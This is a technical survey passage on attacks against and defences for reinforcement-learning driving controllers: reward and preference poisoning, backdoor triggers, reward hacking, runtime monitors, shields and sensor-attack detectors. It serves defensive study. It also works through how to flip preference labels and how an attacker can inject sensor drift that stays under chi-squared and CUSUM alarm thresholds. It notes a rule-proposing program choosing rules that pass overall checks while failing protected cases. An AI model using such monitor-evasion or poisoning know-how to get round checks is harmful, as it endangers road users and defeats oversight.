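### Altered transitions and corrupted labels

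An attacker who controls the simulator can change the effects of actions without changing the rewards. If the simulated car brakes at 9 m/s² and the real one at 6, the controller learns that it can stop from 30 m/s in 50 m when it actually needs 75 m. It may do well in every test on that simulator and then brake 25 m too late on the road.

Rakhsha and colleagues found poisoning the transitions harder than poisoning the rewards. One version of the attack makes every action except the target action more likely to lead to the worst state. This can work only if some states are worse than others, so it fails if every state and action earns the same reward. In a four-state test, no change to the transitions could make the target policy better than the rest by more than 0.85 per step on average, while changing the rewards always worked.

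An attacker can also corrupt a reward model through the human judgements it learns from. People typically watch two recorded drives and say which is better. The usual model gives the probability that they prefer drive A to drive B as 1/(1 + e^−(r_A − r_B)), where r_A and r_B are the scores to be learned. If 70 of 100 people prefer the drive that keeps a safe distance, the fitted difference in score is ln(70/30) = 0.85. If an attacker flips 30 of those 70 labels, only 40 still favour the safe drive and the difference becomes ln(40/60) = −0.41. The reward model then gives the drive with the short gap a higher score, and a controller trained on it will tend to drive close. If 95 people had preferred the safe drive, the attacker would have had to flip at least 46 labels to reverse the majority, so comparisons with narrow majorities take the fewest flipped labels to corrupt.

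*Efficient Preference Poisoning Attack on Offline RLHF* (2026) studies poisoning attacks on learners that use a fixed set of human preferences. These attacks are hard to notice because honest people also disagree. One way to look for them is to have a second, independent group judge some of the same comparisons.

### Backdoors

A backdoor is a hidden behaviour that a particular signal, the trigger, switches on. In *TrojDRL*, Kiourti, Wardega and colleagues (2019) presented what they believed was the first such attack on deep reinforcement learning. They added a small patch to the corner of the image in 20,000 of 80 million training states, or 0.025%. When the patch was present, the learner received a reward of 1 for the attacker's chosen action and −1 for any other. In six Atari games, the resulting controllers played as well as normal ones until the patch appeared, then played badly. Both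 reward values were within the normal range, so a range check would not have detected them. Defences designed for image classifiers also failed.

The trigger can look normal. In *BACKDOORL* (2021), which studied two-player games, an opponent set off the backdoor by standing still. *Poisoning Deep Reinforcement Learning Agents with In-Distribution Triggers* (2021) used triggers that fit in with the normal data and warned that they were easy to embed. On a road, the trigger might be a car ahead that brakes in a certain rhythm. Sensor checks would find nothing wrong, because the car really is braking that way.

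More recent attacks need less access to training. *PNAct* (2025) considers a user who downloads a trained controller or pays someone else to train it, and who may train it further before use. According to *Plan2Cleanse* (2026), one 2025 attack plants the backdoor through a supplied component of the training environment. Another changes the trained network's weights directly, without training data, so inspecting the training data would not reveal it. *Plan2Cleanse* therefore proposes a defence after training that plans ahead by simulating possible courses of action.

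Ordinary testing is a weak defence against backdoors. A million kilometres of normal driving says nothing about a trigger that never appeared during them.

### Flawed rewards without an attacker

A controller can also learn harmful behaviour from a reward that nobody has tampered with. *Modification-Considering Value Learning for Reward Hacking Mitigation in RL* (Opryshko, Jain and Gilitschenski, 2026) classifies a change of policy as reward hacking if it raises the expected return under the training reward but lowers it under the reward the designer intended. Recomputing the rewards from a trusted log can expose a poisoning attack, because the learner receives a different reward from the one the designer wrote. This check can't detect a flaw in the designer's own reward, since the recomputed values would match those the learner received.

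Srinivasan and colleagues ran into this problem while training their ordinary motorway controller. With a large reward for speed, the controller learned to accelerate all the time and crashed early. After they reduced that reward, it learned to avoid collisions but changed lanes endlessly when the neighbouring lanes were empty. They fixed this with a small reward for staying in the right-hand lane.

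Lu, Zhu and Wang (2026), in *Controllable Sim Agents via Behavior Latents*, found a similar fault in simulated road users for testing self-driving cars. Their model generates movements based on recorded traffic and is not a reinforcement learning controller. It can be asked for road users with high scores on safety, map compliance, speed or acceleration. The speed score was a penalty on motion, so a road user could improve it by stopping. When the researchers asked an early version for high scores on speed, 76% of the road users stalled, and the average speed fell to 61% of the recorded average. Judged by the score alone, this version responded about six times as strongly as the final one, whose road users kept 95% of the recorded speed. The researchers concluded that such scores are meaningful only alongside physical checks, such as how many vehicles have stalled or left the road.

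### Testing the reward before training

Designers can find some of these faults before training starts. In *MOVEMO*, Mallozzi, Pardo and colleagues describe a reward function as a set of state machines, each covering one goal, such as keeping to the middle of the road. The designer also specifies properties that the reward should have. A model checker then tests every combination of inputs within stated ranges and produces a counterexample if a property fails.

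Their reward function for a simulated racing car had six state machines with 21 states in total. One property required the speed reward to be negative whenever the car was on a straight road and more than 10 km/h below its target speed. A similar property, such as "a car that stands still on a clear road must receive a negative reward", would have exposed the stalling problem. The checks helped the researchers find and fix mistakes in their reward function. Their software also converted the checked model into the program that issued rewards during training, which made new mistakes less likely.

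The properties themselves can be wrong. One property in the paper applies only if the speed error is below 10 km/h and the car is more than 10 km/h below its target speed. As written, these conditions can never both be true, so the property would hold for any reward function. This may be a misprint, but engineers should also check that each property's condition can occur.

Without other cars on the track, the controller learned to complete 20 laps in an average of 146 episodes with the checked reward function, compared with 303 with an existing one. With opponents, the controller also needed fewer episodes with the checked function, but the car was stuck 37% of the time instead of 30%. A reward function that satisfies every stated property can therefore still lead to poor behaviour.

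Properties of single steps also miss exploits that build up over time. Mallozzi and colleagues give the example of a cleaning robot that is rewarded for each mess it cleans up, and so learns to make more messes. Potential-based shaping avoids this for intermediate rewards. It gives each state s a rating φ(s) and adds γφ(s′) − φ(s) to the reward for moving from s to s′. If the ratings are non-negative, a robot that makes a mess and cleans it up loses at least as much of this added reward as it gains.

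### Screening what the controller learns from

Another defence decides during training which experiences the controller may learn from. Opryshko and colleagues call their method modification-considering value learning (MCVL). It works with algorithms that store past experience and learn from it repeatedly. Each new piece of experience consists of a state, an action, a reward and the next state. MCVL makes two copies of the learner, trains one with the new experience and one without it, and calls the resulting policies π₊ and π₀. A trusted evaluator then estimates the return of each, and MCVL keeps the experience only if

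Ĵ(π₊) ≥ Ĵ(π₀)

The evaluator runs each policy for n steps, scores those steps with a learned reward model, and adds a learned estimate of the return from later steps. It stays frozen during the comparison, so the new experience cannot change the standard used to judge it.

The guarantee depends on the evaluator's accuracy. Let J* be the true return under the intended reward, and suppose that the evaluator's error is at most η for both policies. If MCVL accepts the experience, then

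J*(π₊) ≥ J*(π₀) − 2η

because the evaluator may overrate one policy by η and underrate the other by η. With η = 1, for example, it could score both policies at 99 when their true returns are 98 and 100. By the same reasoning, MCVL rejects any experience that would lower the true return by more than 2η, and never rejects one that would raise it by more than 2η.

If the evaluator knows the true transitions and averages over enough runs, its error satisfies

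η ≤ e_R(1 − γⁿ)/(1 − γ) + γⁿe_Q

where e_R is the largest error of the reward model at any step and e_Q the largest error in the estimate of later return. With γ = 0.99, e_R = 0.01 and e_Q = 5, runs of 100 steps give a possible loss 2η of about 4.9. Runs of 300 steps reduce it to about 2.4. The guarantee covers one comparison at a time, so it does not rule out a series of small losses that add up.

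Opryshko and colleagues tested MCVL on four grid worlds and three simulated robot tasks that contained false rewards. In one task, a robot arm could earn a bonus of 50 by holding its hand near a hidden button. Ordinary learners exploited the false rewards, while MCVL performed about as well as a learner trained on the intended reward. Comparing the policies after a single training step did not reliably prevent exploitation, because one step barely changes a policy. On the robot tasks, training took 1.8 to 4.2 times as long as usual.

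MCVL needs some initial experience that contains no reward hacking. In a test without such experience, it did no better than the ordinary learner. It also cannot correct a mistake that the evaluator shares. For example, a controller in a boat-racing game collected boosts instead of following the track. MCVL would not prevent this if its reward model had learned to reward the boosts.

The MCVL paper does not test the method against a deliberate attacker, who could get around it in two obvious ways. The attacker could corrupt the evaluator by poisoning the initial experience. They could also make only small changes, because MCVL saves time by skipping the full comparison and accepting any experience whose reward is close to the prediction.

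### What an action gate still prevents

None of these defences is certain to work, so it matters that a gate can also limit a controller trained on a bad reward. The gate's rule uses the model, the state estimate and the safe set but not the reward, so a poisoned reward or a backdoor in the controller does not by itself weaken the gate.

In the motorway example, a controller that has learned to drive close to the vehicle ahead will keep closing the gap, and the gate will keep stopping it at the minimum. A high intervention rate can therefore indicate a bad reward. The intervention rate gives no early warning of a backdoor, because the controller behaves normally until the trigger appears. Even then, the gate may not intervene if the hidden behaviour breaks no rule. For example, a rule that covers only the vehicle ahead would not stop the controller from braking hard in front of a lorry for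 no reason.

The gate also has to be independent of the simulator and labellers used to train the controller and its reward model. If the gate's braking model came from the manipulated simulator, the gate will make the same error as the controller and let it brake 25 m too late. If the gate learned which situations are unsafe from the people who labelled the drives for the reward model, one set of corrupted labels can cause errors in both the gate and the reward model.

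A bad reward can also cause many harms that a rule about collisions does not cover. A car that stops on an empty motorway keeps a safe distance from other vehicles, and one that changes lanes endlessly may never hit another car. To prevent the car from stopping, the designer could add a rule such as "never stand still for more than ten seconds while the lane ahead is clear".

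## Turning a safety requirement into a rule a monitor can check

For a monitor to check a requirement such as "the car must not hit anything", an engineer has to turn it into a condition that the monitor can compute from data. The engineer has to specify the bad event, the measurable quantities that reveal it, the time allowed for a reaction and the acceptable risk. In the motorway example, the bad event is a collision with the vehicle ahead. The quantities are the gap and the two cars' speeds, and the car might have half a second to react once the gap becomes too small.

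The acceptable risk cannot be zero, because a car surrounded by others on a motorway cannot stop them from steering into it. *On a Formal Model of Safe and Scalable Self-driving Cars* (Shalev-Shwartz, Shammah and Shashua, 2017) puts the risk of a fatal accident at about one in a million per hour of human driving and proposes a target a thousand times lower. Its model, Responsibility-Sensitive Safety (RSS), requires only that the car never cause an accident, and makes explicit assumptions about what other drivers may do. The tolerated risk must then cover cases where those assumptions fail, such as when a driver brakes harder than the model assumes.

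### Driving rules in temporal logic

Temporal logic adds operators for time to ordinary true-or-false statements. Linear temporal logic (LTL), which Amir Pnueli introduced for computer programs in 1977, describes a run as a sequence of steps.

| Formula | Meaning | Driving rule |
|---|---|---|
| G ¬collision | Always: at no step is there a collision | Never collide |
| F arrived | Eventually: the car has arrived at some step | Reach the destination |
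| G(red → X braking) | Whenever the light is red, the car brakes at the next step | Brake for red lights |
| stopped U green | The car stays stopped until the light turns green, which it must do at some point | Wait at the light |

Signal temporal logic (STL), which Oded Maler and Dejan Nickovic introduced in 2004, deals with measured numbers and real time. Its basic statements compare a number with a threshold, such as "gap − 5 ≥ 0", and its operators carry time windows. For example, F₍₀,₀.₅₎ braking means that the car brakes at some point in the next half second. *Shielded Reinforcement Learning Under Dynamic Temporal Logic Constraints* (Yüksel, Buyukkocak and Aksaray, 2026) used STL to make a simulated robot recharge regularly while it learned another task. From each of the first 210 steps, the robot had to reach one of two moving chargers within 90 steps, so a monitor may need 300 steps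 of data to decide whether the robot obeyed.

Researchers have translated parts of traffic law into these logics. *Formalizing Traffic Rules for Machine Interpretability* (2020) found that STL work at the time covered basic rules such as speed limits and safe distance but not overtaking or zipper merges. *SanDRA* (2025), a system that checks driving decisions made by a language model, includes the German safe-distance rule. *Temporal Logic Formalisation of ISO 34502 Critical Scenarios* (2024) observes that formal traffic rules mostly use "always", while its own descriptions of hazardous situations mostly use "eventually" and "until".

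### What a monitor can report during a run

A monitor can check only the part of the run that has already happened. *Runtime Verification for LTL and TLTL* (Bauer, Leucker and Schallhart, 2007) therefore uses three verdicts. The monitor returns "true" if every possible continuation of the run satisfies the formula, "false" if every continuation violates it, and "inconclusive" otherwise.

"Never collide" is a safety property. A single collision makes it permanently false, but the verdict stays inconclusive however long the car drives without one, because a collision could still happen. "Eventually arrive" is a liveness property. It becomes true when the car arrives, but no finite delay makes it false, because the car could still arrive later.

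| Rule | Can the verdict become "false"? | Can it become "true"? |
|---|---|---|
| Never collide | Yes, at the collision | No |
| Eventually arrive | No | Yes, on arrival |
| Arrive within 30 minutes | Yes, after 30 minutes | Yes, on arrival |
| Whenever the gap is unsafe, eventually brake | No | No |
| Whenever the gap is unsafe, brake within 0.5 s | Yes, after 0.5 s without braking | No |

A monitor for the fourth rule would be useless because it could only report "inconclusive". Adding a deadline turns the rule into a safety property that a monitor can check.

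At ten steps a second, a monitor for the rule with the 0.5-second deadline needs only a counter. The counter starts at 0 and moves to 1 when the gap is unsafe and the car is not braking. It then rises by one at each further step without braking and returns to 0 when the car brakes. The monitor reports a violation if the counter reaches 6. This is a finite automaton with seven states, one for each value of the counter. Bauer and colleagues give a procedure for generating the smallest such automaton from an LTL formula.

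A gate has to act before the verdict becomes "false". Some monitors help by splitting "inconclusive" into "presumably true" and "presumably false". In the example, the counter would be at 0 for the first and between 1 and 5 for the second. But the automaton doesn't model physics, so it cannot detect when a collision has become unavoidable. In *Towards Verification-Driven Control Learning*, Mitsch notes that STL users have to write predictive conditions for this by hand. For following another car, the condition is a minimum gap that depends on speed.

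### The safe following distance

RSS derives this gap from a worst case. The front car suddenly brakes as hard as the model allows. The rear car keeps accelerating during its response time and then brakes only as hard as the model guarantees. The minimum gap is

d_min = max(0, v_r τ + ½aτ² + (v_r + aτ)²/(2b_r) − v_f²/(2b_f))

Here v_r and v_f are the speeds of the rear and front cars, τ is the response time and a is the rear car's greatest acceleration. The rear car can brake at b_r or more, and the front car brakes at b_f or less. Suppose that both cars travel at 20 m/s, with τ = 0.5 s, a = 2 m/s², b_r = 4 m/s² and b_f = 8 m/s²:

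- During the response time, the rear car covers 20 × 0.5 + ½ × 2 × 0.5² = 10.25 m and speeds up to 21 m/s.
- It then needs 21²/(2 × 4) = 55.125 m to stop.
- The front car stops within 20²/(2 × 8) = 25 m.

The minimum gap is 10.25 + 55.125 − 25 ≈ 40.4 m. The formula compares only the two stopping points, which is enough because the front car brakes harder in the worst case. Once the speeds are equal, the gap keeps shrinking until both cars have stopped, so it is smallest either at the beginning or at the end.

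RSS also prescribes a "proper response". When the gap becomes unsafe, the rear car has the response time τ to react. After that, it must brake at b_r or more until the gap is safe again, and if it stops before then, it must stay stopped until the gap is safe. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues prove that a car following this rule never hits the car ahead, provided that the front car does not brake harder than b_f or drive backwards.

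### Robustness values

A robustness value measures how far the system is from breaking a rule, as well as whether the rule holds. A true-or-false answer treats gaps of 41 m and 100 m alike. The idea comes from a 2009 paper by Georgios Fainekos and George Pappas, which recent work such as *Shielding for Higher-Order Safety* (2026) cites. For the rule "gap ≥ d_min", the robustness is gap − d_min, and a negative value means the rule is broken. With d_min = 40.375 m, a gap of 45 m has a robustness of +4.625 m, and a gap of 38 m has a robustness of −2.375 m.

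The values for longer formulas follow from simple arithmetic. "Not" reverses the sign, "and" takes the smaller value, and "or" takes the larger. "Always" takes the smallest value over time, and "eventually" takes the largest. If the margin is 4.6, 3.1, 1.2 and 2.0 m at four successive steps, the robustness of "always keep a safe gap" is 1.2 m so far. Later steps can lower this value but not raise it, so a monitor needs to store only this one number.

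A robustness of 4.625 m means that the rule still holds if the true gap is up to 4.625 m shorter than the measured one. An attacker who can change the distance reading by 5 m could therefore hide a violation. The margin gives less protection against errors in speed. If the rear car's true speed is 21 m/s instead of the measured 20 m/s, the minimum gap rises to 46.25 m, so a gap of 45 m is too short.

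Engineers must also take care when combining rules with different units. If the car is 1 m/s below the speed limit and has 4.6 m to spare in the gap, "and" returns the smaller number, 1, even though metres and metres per second are not comparable. One remedy is to divide each margin by the largest error expected in that quantity.

### Checking whether the model still holds

As in the earlier example of a hostile driver, the gap is safe only if the front car brakes no harder than the model assumes. If the front car can brake at 10 m/s² instead of 8 m/s², the minimum gap rises to 45.375 m, so the 45 m gap is too short even though it appeared to have a margin of more than 4 m.

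A model-validity monitor looks for such mismatches during the drive. Strauss and Mitsch (2023), in *Slow Down, Move Over*, proved the RSS following rule in the theorem prover KeYmaera X. Their proof covers every controller that stays within the rule, however it chooses among the permitted actions. They then used ModelPlex to convert the proved model into arithmetic checks on measurements. Because the proof is completed in advance, the car only has to evaluate these formulas as it drives. If the system started in a state that the proof covers, and the checks show that the model permits the step the system has just taken, the new state is also safe.

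ModelPlex produces two kinds of check. A controller monitor tests a proposed action before the machinery carries it out. A model monitor tests afterwards whether the system moved as the equations predict. For example, if the model assumes that the front car brakes at no more than 8 m/s², a front car travelling at 20 m/s should still be going at least 19.2 m/s a tenth of a second later. If its measured speed is 19.0 m/s, either the model or the measurement is wrong. However, a front car that can brake at 10 m/s² will pass this check until it actually brakes harder than 8 m/s².

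Fulton and Platzer, in *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Formal Methods*, used both monitors to constrain a learning controller, and called the method justified speculative control. At each step, the algorithm does the following:

1. It checks whether the last movement matches the model.
2. If it does, the controller may choose only among the actions that the controller monitor accepts.
3. If it does not, the controller may choose any action, because the proof no longer says which ones are safe.

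They prove that every state the controller reaches is safe as long as the model is accurate. After a mismatch, that guarantee lapses.

The method was tested on a simple cruise-control task with 12,848 starting states. After 100,000 training steps, an ordinary learner crashed from 10,492 of them, while the constrained learner, which accepted only verified actions, never crashed. However, the constrained learner fell too far behind the lead car from 12,375 states and followed it steadily from only 473, compared with 72 for the ordinary learner.

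In another test, the simulator shifted the cars' relative position by two units at random, which the model did not allow for. With a 5% chance of a shift, the constrained learner crashed from between 3 and 7 starting states, depending on how long it had trained. When the chance rose to 50%, it crashed from 41. Rewarding the learner for returning to situations that the model describes reduced this to 34. For a real vehicle, Mitsch proposes switching to a trusted fallback controller after a failed check, which helps only if that controller can cope with the mismatch.

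An engineer who is unsure which model is right can begin with several. *Verifiably Safe Off-Model Reinforcement Learning* (Fulton and Platzer, 2019) allows only actions that are safe under every model still in use, and discards a model when measurements contradict it. Suppose the rear car's brakes might achieve 4 m/s² or 6 m/s², depending on the road surface. The car must at first keep the 40.4 m gap. If a hard braking test rules out 4 m/s², the minimum gap falls to 22 m. The method remains safe only if the original set included an accurate model, and here a test on dry asphalt would not show how well the car brakes on a wet bridge further on.

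### Errors in the rule itself

A monitor can work perfectly and still enforce the wrong rule. For example, a controller can satisfy "Whenever the gap is unsafe, brake within 0.5 s" by tapping the brakes about twice a second while the gap stays unsafe. The proper response in RSS closes this loophole by requiring continuous braking once the response time has passed.

Sometimes an entire rule is missing. The following-distance rule assumes that the front car never moves backwards, so it does not cover a car that rolls back down a hill. It also does not cover cutting in, right of way or places with poor visibility, for which RSS has separate rules. Replaying recorded accidents and near misses through the monitor can reveal such gaps. If every robustness value stayed positive until the impact, a rule is missing or an existing rule relied on a wrong assumption.

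A rule may also depend on a quantity that the car cannot measure. The minimum gap, for example, depends on how hard the front car can brake, so the designer has to assume a limit. An infinite limit would be the most cautious choice, but it amounts to treating every car ahead as stationary. The minimum gap at 20 m/s would then be 65.4 m, and Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues note that traffic could not flow normally. They argue that regulators should set the limit. For quantities that the system can estimate as it runs, *Adaptive Shielding via Parametric Safety Proofs* (2025) starts with cautious bounds and tightens them as observations come in, without changing the safety condition.

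Finally, a set of rules can be so strict that no action satisfies it. *Adaptive GR(1)-Specification Repair for Liveness-Preserving Shielding in Reinforcement Learning* (Georgescu, Goodall and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a mine pump that must run when the water is high, to prevent flooding, and stay off when methane is present, to prevent an explosion. The designer assumed that high water and methane never occur together. If they do, no action satisfies both rules. Software can find such conflicts before deployment by computing which actions satisfy the rules in each state, but only in states that the designer's assumptions allow.

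Physical limits can make a timed rule impossible to meet. In Yüksel and colleagues' simulations, the robot sometimes could not reach a moving charger before the deadline, even at full speed. Their method then relaxes the rule by as little as possible, so that the robot arrives slightly late. A short delay may be acceptable when recharging a battery, but a car that brakes slightly late may crash. During training, the robot met the recharging rule in 99.56% of cases. It met a harder set of rules, which added timed visits to two randomly moving targets, in 95.2% of cases.

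### Rules that change during operation

Georgescu and colleagues' system repairs an impossible rule while the controller is in use. When it detects high water and methane together, it drops the assumption that this cannot happen. It then checks whether the rules can still be satisfied and weakens them if not. In the mine, the repaired rule requires pumping only when there is no methane.

In tests, a controller with an unrepaired shield for both rules complied throughout training but failed in deployment, where water and methane did occur together. The controller with the repaired shield complied in both. Compliance was measured against the repaired rule, so the mine could still flood while methane was present. Weakening a rule as little as possible does not ensure that the less important rule is the one relaxed. Designers should therefore decide in advance which requirements the software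 may relax.

*Protected Cores Are Not Enough* (Lanotte, 2026) addresses the danger that a learning system will eliminate violations by weakening its own rule. An AI program may propose rule changes, but a separate program, the governor, decides whether they take effect. The rules have the form "after trigger A, response B must follow within a set time, with at least a set probability". The designer marks some triggers and responses as protected, so no revision may remove them, and fixes the range of permitted deadlines and probabilities.

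The monitor judges each trigger by the version of the rule in force when the trigger occurred. Suppose the gap becomes unsafe under a rule that allows 0.5 seconds for braking, and a new version allowing 0.8 seconds takes effect 0.3 seconds later. The car still has to brake within 0.5 seconds. Otherwise, a rule change could retroactively turn a violation into a success.

Before a new version takes effect, the governor tests it on data collected after the proposal was chosen. Lanotte shows that the overall success rate is not enough. Suppose a car has to respond to 1,000 braking manoeuvres by the vehicle ahead, 50 of them emergency stops. If it responds in time to all the ordinary ones and none of the emergency stops, its success rate is 95%, which would satisfy a rule requiring 90%. The governor therefore also tests the protected triggers separately. This takes longer when they are rare. If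 they make up 5% of all triggers, collecting 100 of them requires about 2,000 triggers.

In Lanotte's experiments with artificial data, the proposing program ranked candidate rules by their predicted overall success. It chose rules that failed on protected triggers, even though nobody had designed it to attack the system. The governor limits the probability of ever accepting a rule that the test data do not support, however many revisions the program proposes. Applying that result to future driving also requires assuming that conditions stay as they were during the test.

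The machine can also change, for example when a car gets new tyres or starts towing a trailer. *Keeping Shielded Data-Driven Controllers Safe Under System Evolution via Model Consistency* (2026) treats the shield and the controller as two of several linked models of the same system, with explicit conditions for when they agree. If a trailer reduces the car's guaranteed braking from 4 to 3 m/s², the minimum gap at 20 m/s rises from 40.4 to 58.75 m, and a shield that still assumes 4 m/s² will let the car drive too close.

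## Checking sensor data before the controller acts on it

A monitor can enforce the right following distance and still fail because its measurement of the gap is wrong. Input checks test for such errors before the data reach the controller or the gate. It makes sense to start with the checks that need the least computation.

| Check | What it catches | What it misses | Delay |
|---|---|---|---|
| Authenticity and timing | Forged, repeated and late messages | False readings from a genuine sensor | Almost none |
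| Range and rate limits | Impossible values and jumps | Errors that grow at a possible speed | At most one step |
| Physical prediction | Readings that do not fit the expected motion | Slow drift that resembles real motion | One step for large jumps, many for small errors |
| Agreement between sensors | Errors in one sensor | Errors that several sensors share | Until the slowest sensor reports |
| Distance from training data | Unfamiliar situations and many faults | False readings that look ordinary | About 11 steps for the best detectors in a recent test |

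### Authenticity and timing

An attacker with access to the car's internal network can send messages that appear to come from the radar. To guard against this, the radar and the onboard computer can share a secret key. The radar uses the key to compute a short authentication code for each message, and the computer rejects any message whose code does not match. If the code also covers a counter and the time of measurement, the computer can reject old messages that someone has recorded and resent. These codes take computing time and network capacity. Koley, Adhikary and Dey (2021), in *An RL-Based Adaptive Detection Strategy to Secure Cyber-Physical Systems*, considered conventional encryption and authentication too demanding for most control systems with tight deadlines.

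An authentic message can still be misleading. Al-Eryani (2026), in *Runtime Assurance Under Measurement Attack*, gives an example from mobile networks, where learned controllers rely on reports from phones. An attacker can create a radio condition that a phone then reports truthfully, so the report passes every cryptographic check. Similarly, the stereo cameras fooled by projected patterns sent genuine images.

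A late reading can look normal, as in the delay attacks on driving controllers, so timing needs its own check. *OOD-RL-Bench* (Mittag, Dazeley and Vamplew, 2026) tested eight anomaly detectors on a simulated lunar lander and included a fault that replaced current observations with earlier ones. The best detector scored 0.697 on this fault, where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. Comparing the time of measurement with the current time would reveal such a delay at once, unless an attacker can alter the clocks or the recorded time.

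### Range and rate limits

A radar with a range of 200 m should never report a gap of 300 m, or a negative one. If no vehicle on the road exceeds 60 m/s, the gap measured from a car travelling at 30 m/s can also change by at most about 3 m in a tenth of a second. Checking this takes one subtraction and one comparison. But an attacker who stays just within the limit can add 20 m to the reading in seven such intervals.

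The rate limit applies only while the radar is tracking the same vehicle. When the car ahead changes lane, the radar starts measuring the distance to the next vehicle, and the gap can jump from 40 m to 60 m without any error. A program that discarded every jump would also discard the first reading of a stationary queue. A reading that fails this check should therefore count as suspect until other data explain the jump.

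### Agreement with a physical prediction

The next check compares each reading with a prediction. A Kalman filter, the standard estimator for this purpose, predicts the next state from a model of the motion and then corrects its estimate when the reading arrives. The difference between the reading and the prediction is the residual:

rₖ = yₖ − Cx̂ₖ

Here yₖ is the reading at step k, x̂ₖ is the predicted state, and C converts the state into the reading that the sensor should give. If the filter predicts a gap of 44 m and the radar reports 45 m, the residual is 1 m. Murguia and Ruths (2017), in *Characterization of Model-Based Detectors for CPS Sensor Faults/Attacks*, analyse two ways to turn residuals into alarms. The chi-squared test raises an alarm if

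zₖ = rₖᵀΣ⁻¹rₖ > α

where Σ is the covariance matrix of the residuals in normal operation. For a single reading, zₖ is simply (rₖ/σ)², the squared residual measured in units of its normal standard deviation σ.

The threshold α determines how often noise alone causes an alarm. The table below assumes that σ is 0.3 m, the noise is normally distributed, and the test runs ten times a second. Its last column shows how quickly an attacker could build up a 20 m error by adding as much as the threshold allows at each step, if the estimator absorbs all of it.

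| Alarm if the residual exceeds | False alarms | Steps to a hidden error of 20 m |
|---|---|---|
| 0.6 m (2σ) | About 1,640 an hour | 34 |
| 0.9 m (3σ) | About 97 an hour | 23 |
| 1.2 m (4σ) | About 2 an hour | 17 |
| 1.5 m (5σ) | About one every 48 hours | 14 |

### Small errors that add up

The chi-squared test judges each step separately, so it has no memory of small errors that keep recurring. The cumulative-sum detector, or CUSUM, which Page introduced in 1954, adds them up. A simple version in metres is

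Sₖ = max(0, Sₖ₋₁ + |rₖ| − κ), with an alarm if Sₖ > h

The sum S starts at 0. The allowance κ is subtracted at every step so that normal noise does not accumulate, and h is the alarm level. Murguia and Ruths use zₖ in place of |rₖ|, which lets the detector combine several readings with different units. With κ = 0.5 m and h = 3 m:

- A sudden jump of 20 m raises S to 19.5 m and triggers an alarm at once.
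- A residual of 1 m at every step adds 0.5 m to S each time, so the alarm comes at the seventh step. A single-step test with a threshold of 1.5 m would never detect this error.
- An error that grows by 0.4 m per step produces residuals of only 0.4 m if the estimator absorbs each increase. S stays at 0, and the error reaches 20 m after 50 steps, or five seconds.

In the third case, the car ahead appears to be travelling 4 m/s faster than it is. Drivers often speed up by that much, so the detector cannot identify the error from the gap readings alone. Many radars also measure relative speed directly, so the detector can check the gap readings against that speed, unless the attacker falsifies both.

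How much the estimator absorbs depends on its gain L, which sets how strongly it corrects its estimate after each reading. In Murguia and Ruths' model, the estimation error e develops as

eₖ₊₁ = (F − LC)eₖ − Lδₖ + noise

where F describes the system's motion and δₖ is the false offset in the reading. Take the simplest case, an estimator that tracks only the gap and corrects it by a fraction L of each residual. If the offset grows by d metres per step, the residual settles at d/L. With L = 0.5, a drift of 0.4 m per step gives a residual of 0.8 m, and the alarm comes at the 13th step, when the offset is 5.2 m. To stay hidden, the attacker has to slow down to 0.25 m per step, and then needs 80 steps to reach 20 m.

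A low gain makes drift easier to detect, but it also makes the estimator slower to respond to real changes. A low gain helps detection much less if the estimator calculates relative speed from successive gap readings, because its predictions then come to include the drift.

### False alarms, delay and undetected error

The CUSUM formula also gives a limit on the error that can build up without an alarm. S is always at least as large as the sum of all the terms |r| − κ so far. If n steps pass without an alarm, then

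|r₁| + |r₂| + … + |rₙ| ≤ h + nκ

If the estimator fully incorporates every residual, an attacker who knows the detector's settings and can see the true readings can push the estimate off by 3 + 50 × 0.5 = 28 m after 50 steps.

Raising the alarm threshold h reduces false alarms, but it adds a fixed amount to the total error that can go undetected. It also delays detection, because a constant residual d that exceeds the allowance κ takes roughly h/(d − κ) steps to trigger an alarm. Raising κ also reduces false alarms, but it adds to the undetected error at every step, so over time this soon adds more error than raising h.

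Noise limits how far κ can be lowered. Normally distributed noise produces an average |r| of about 0.8σ, or 0.24 m in this example. If κ is below that, S keeps climbing and eventually causes a false alarm, however high h is. Even with κ at 0.24 m, an attacker could build up a 20 m error in 71 steps, or about seven seconds. No choice of settings eliminates the hidden error, so the system needs another source of information to correct the estimate occasionally.

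One way to compare detectors is by the error an attacker can cause while staying hidden. *On Reachable Sets of Hidden CPS Sensor Attacks* (2017) calculates bounds on the estimation errors that an attacker can cause without changing the alarm rate. *Simulation and Real-World Evaluation of Attack Detection Schemes* (2018) compares four detectors, including the chi-squared test and CUSUM, by their false-alarm rates and by the range of errors possible without an alarm. A detection rate measured on a fixed set of attacks is less informative because a new attacker can adapt to the detector.

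### Adaptive thresholds and hidden signals

Koley and colleagues tried to avoid the trade-off by changing the threshold during operation. Their detector adds up zₖ over the last few steps, and a reinforcement learning program chooses the number of steps and the threshold. They trained this program for 3,000 simulated episodes against a second learning program that injected false data into a vehicle's position readings and commands. A third program learned to return the vehicle to its preferred operating region after an alarm.

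The detector caught 91% of the strongest attack and had an average false-alarm rate of 4% without an attack. It also raised an alarm before the vehicle left the preferred region, which extends 7.5 m either side of its intended path. These two rates come from different thresholds, though. The detector used a threshold of 12 when there was no attack, but under attack it started with a threshold of 1 over a four-step window, which normal noise alone would exceed about 91% of the time. The scheme therefore works only if the detector lowers its threshold at the right moments. The study tested this on one simple vehicle model against an attacker from the same training process.

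The computer can also test the sensors actively by adding small random changes, called a watermark, to its commands and checking whether the readings show the effects. A recording of earlier readings will not show them. The watermark also makes the control slightly worse. *DynaMark* (2025), designed for industrial machine tools, uses reinforcement learning to strengthen the watermark when the detector is uncertain and weaken it otherwise.

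### Hijacked feedback without a physical model

A controller trained without a model of the physics has no physical prediction to compare with its readings. *Fundamental Limits of Man-in-the-Middle Attack Detection in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning* (Rani and Franceschetti, 2026) shows that such a controller can use its own reward estimates instead. The attacker in the paper first watches the system to learn how it behaves, then takes over the machinery and sends the controller invented readings that match the learned behavior.

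The controller has learned Q̂(x, u), the expected return from taking action u in state x, and V̂(x′), the expected return from the next state x′. If these estimates are accurate and the feedback is genuine, the deviation

D = Q̂(x, u) − r − γV̂(x′)

averages out to about zero. The test calculates this average separately for each combination of state and action. It raises an alarm if any average is larger in size than (1 + γ)ε, where ε is an upper limit on the error in Q̂.

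Rani and Franceschetti prove that, given enough data, the test detects the attack and avoids false alarms if and only if

Φ > 2(1 + γ)ε

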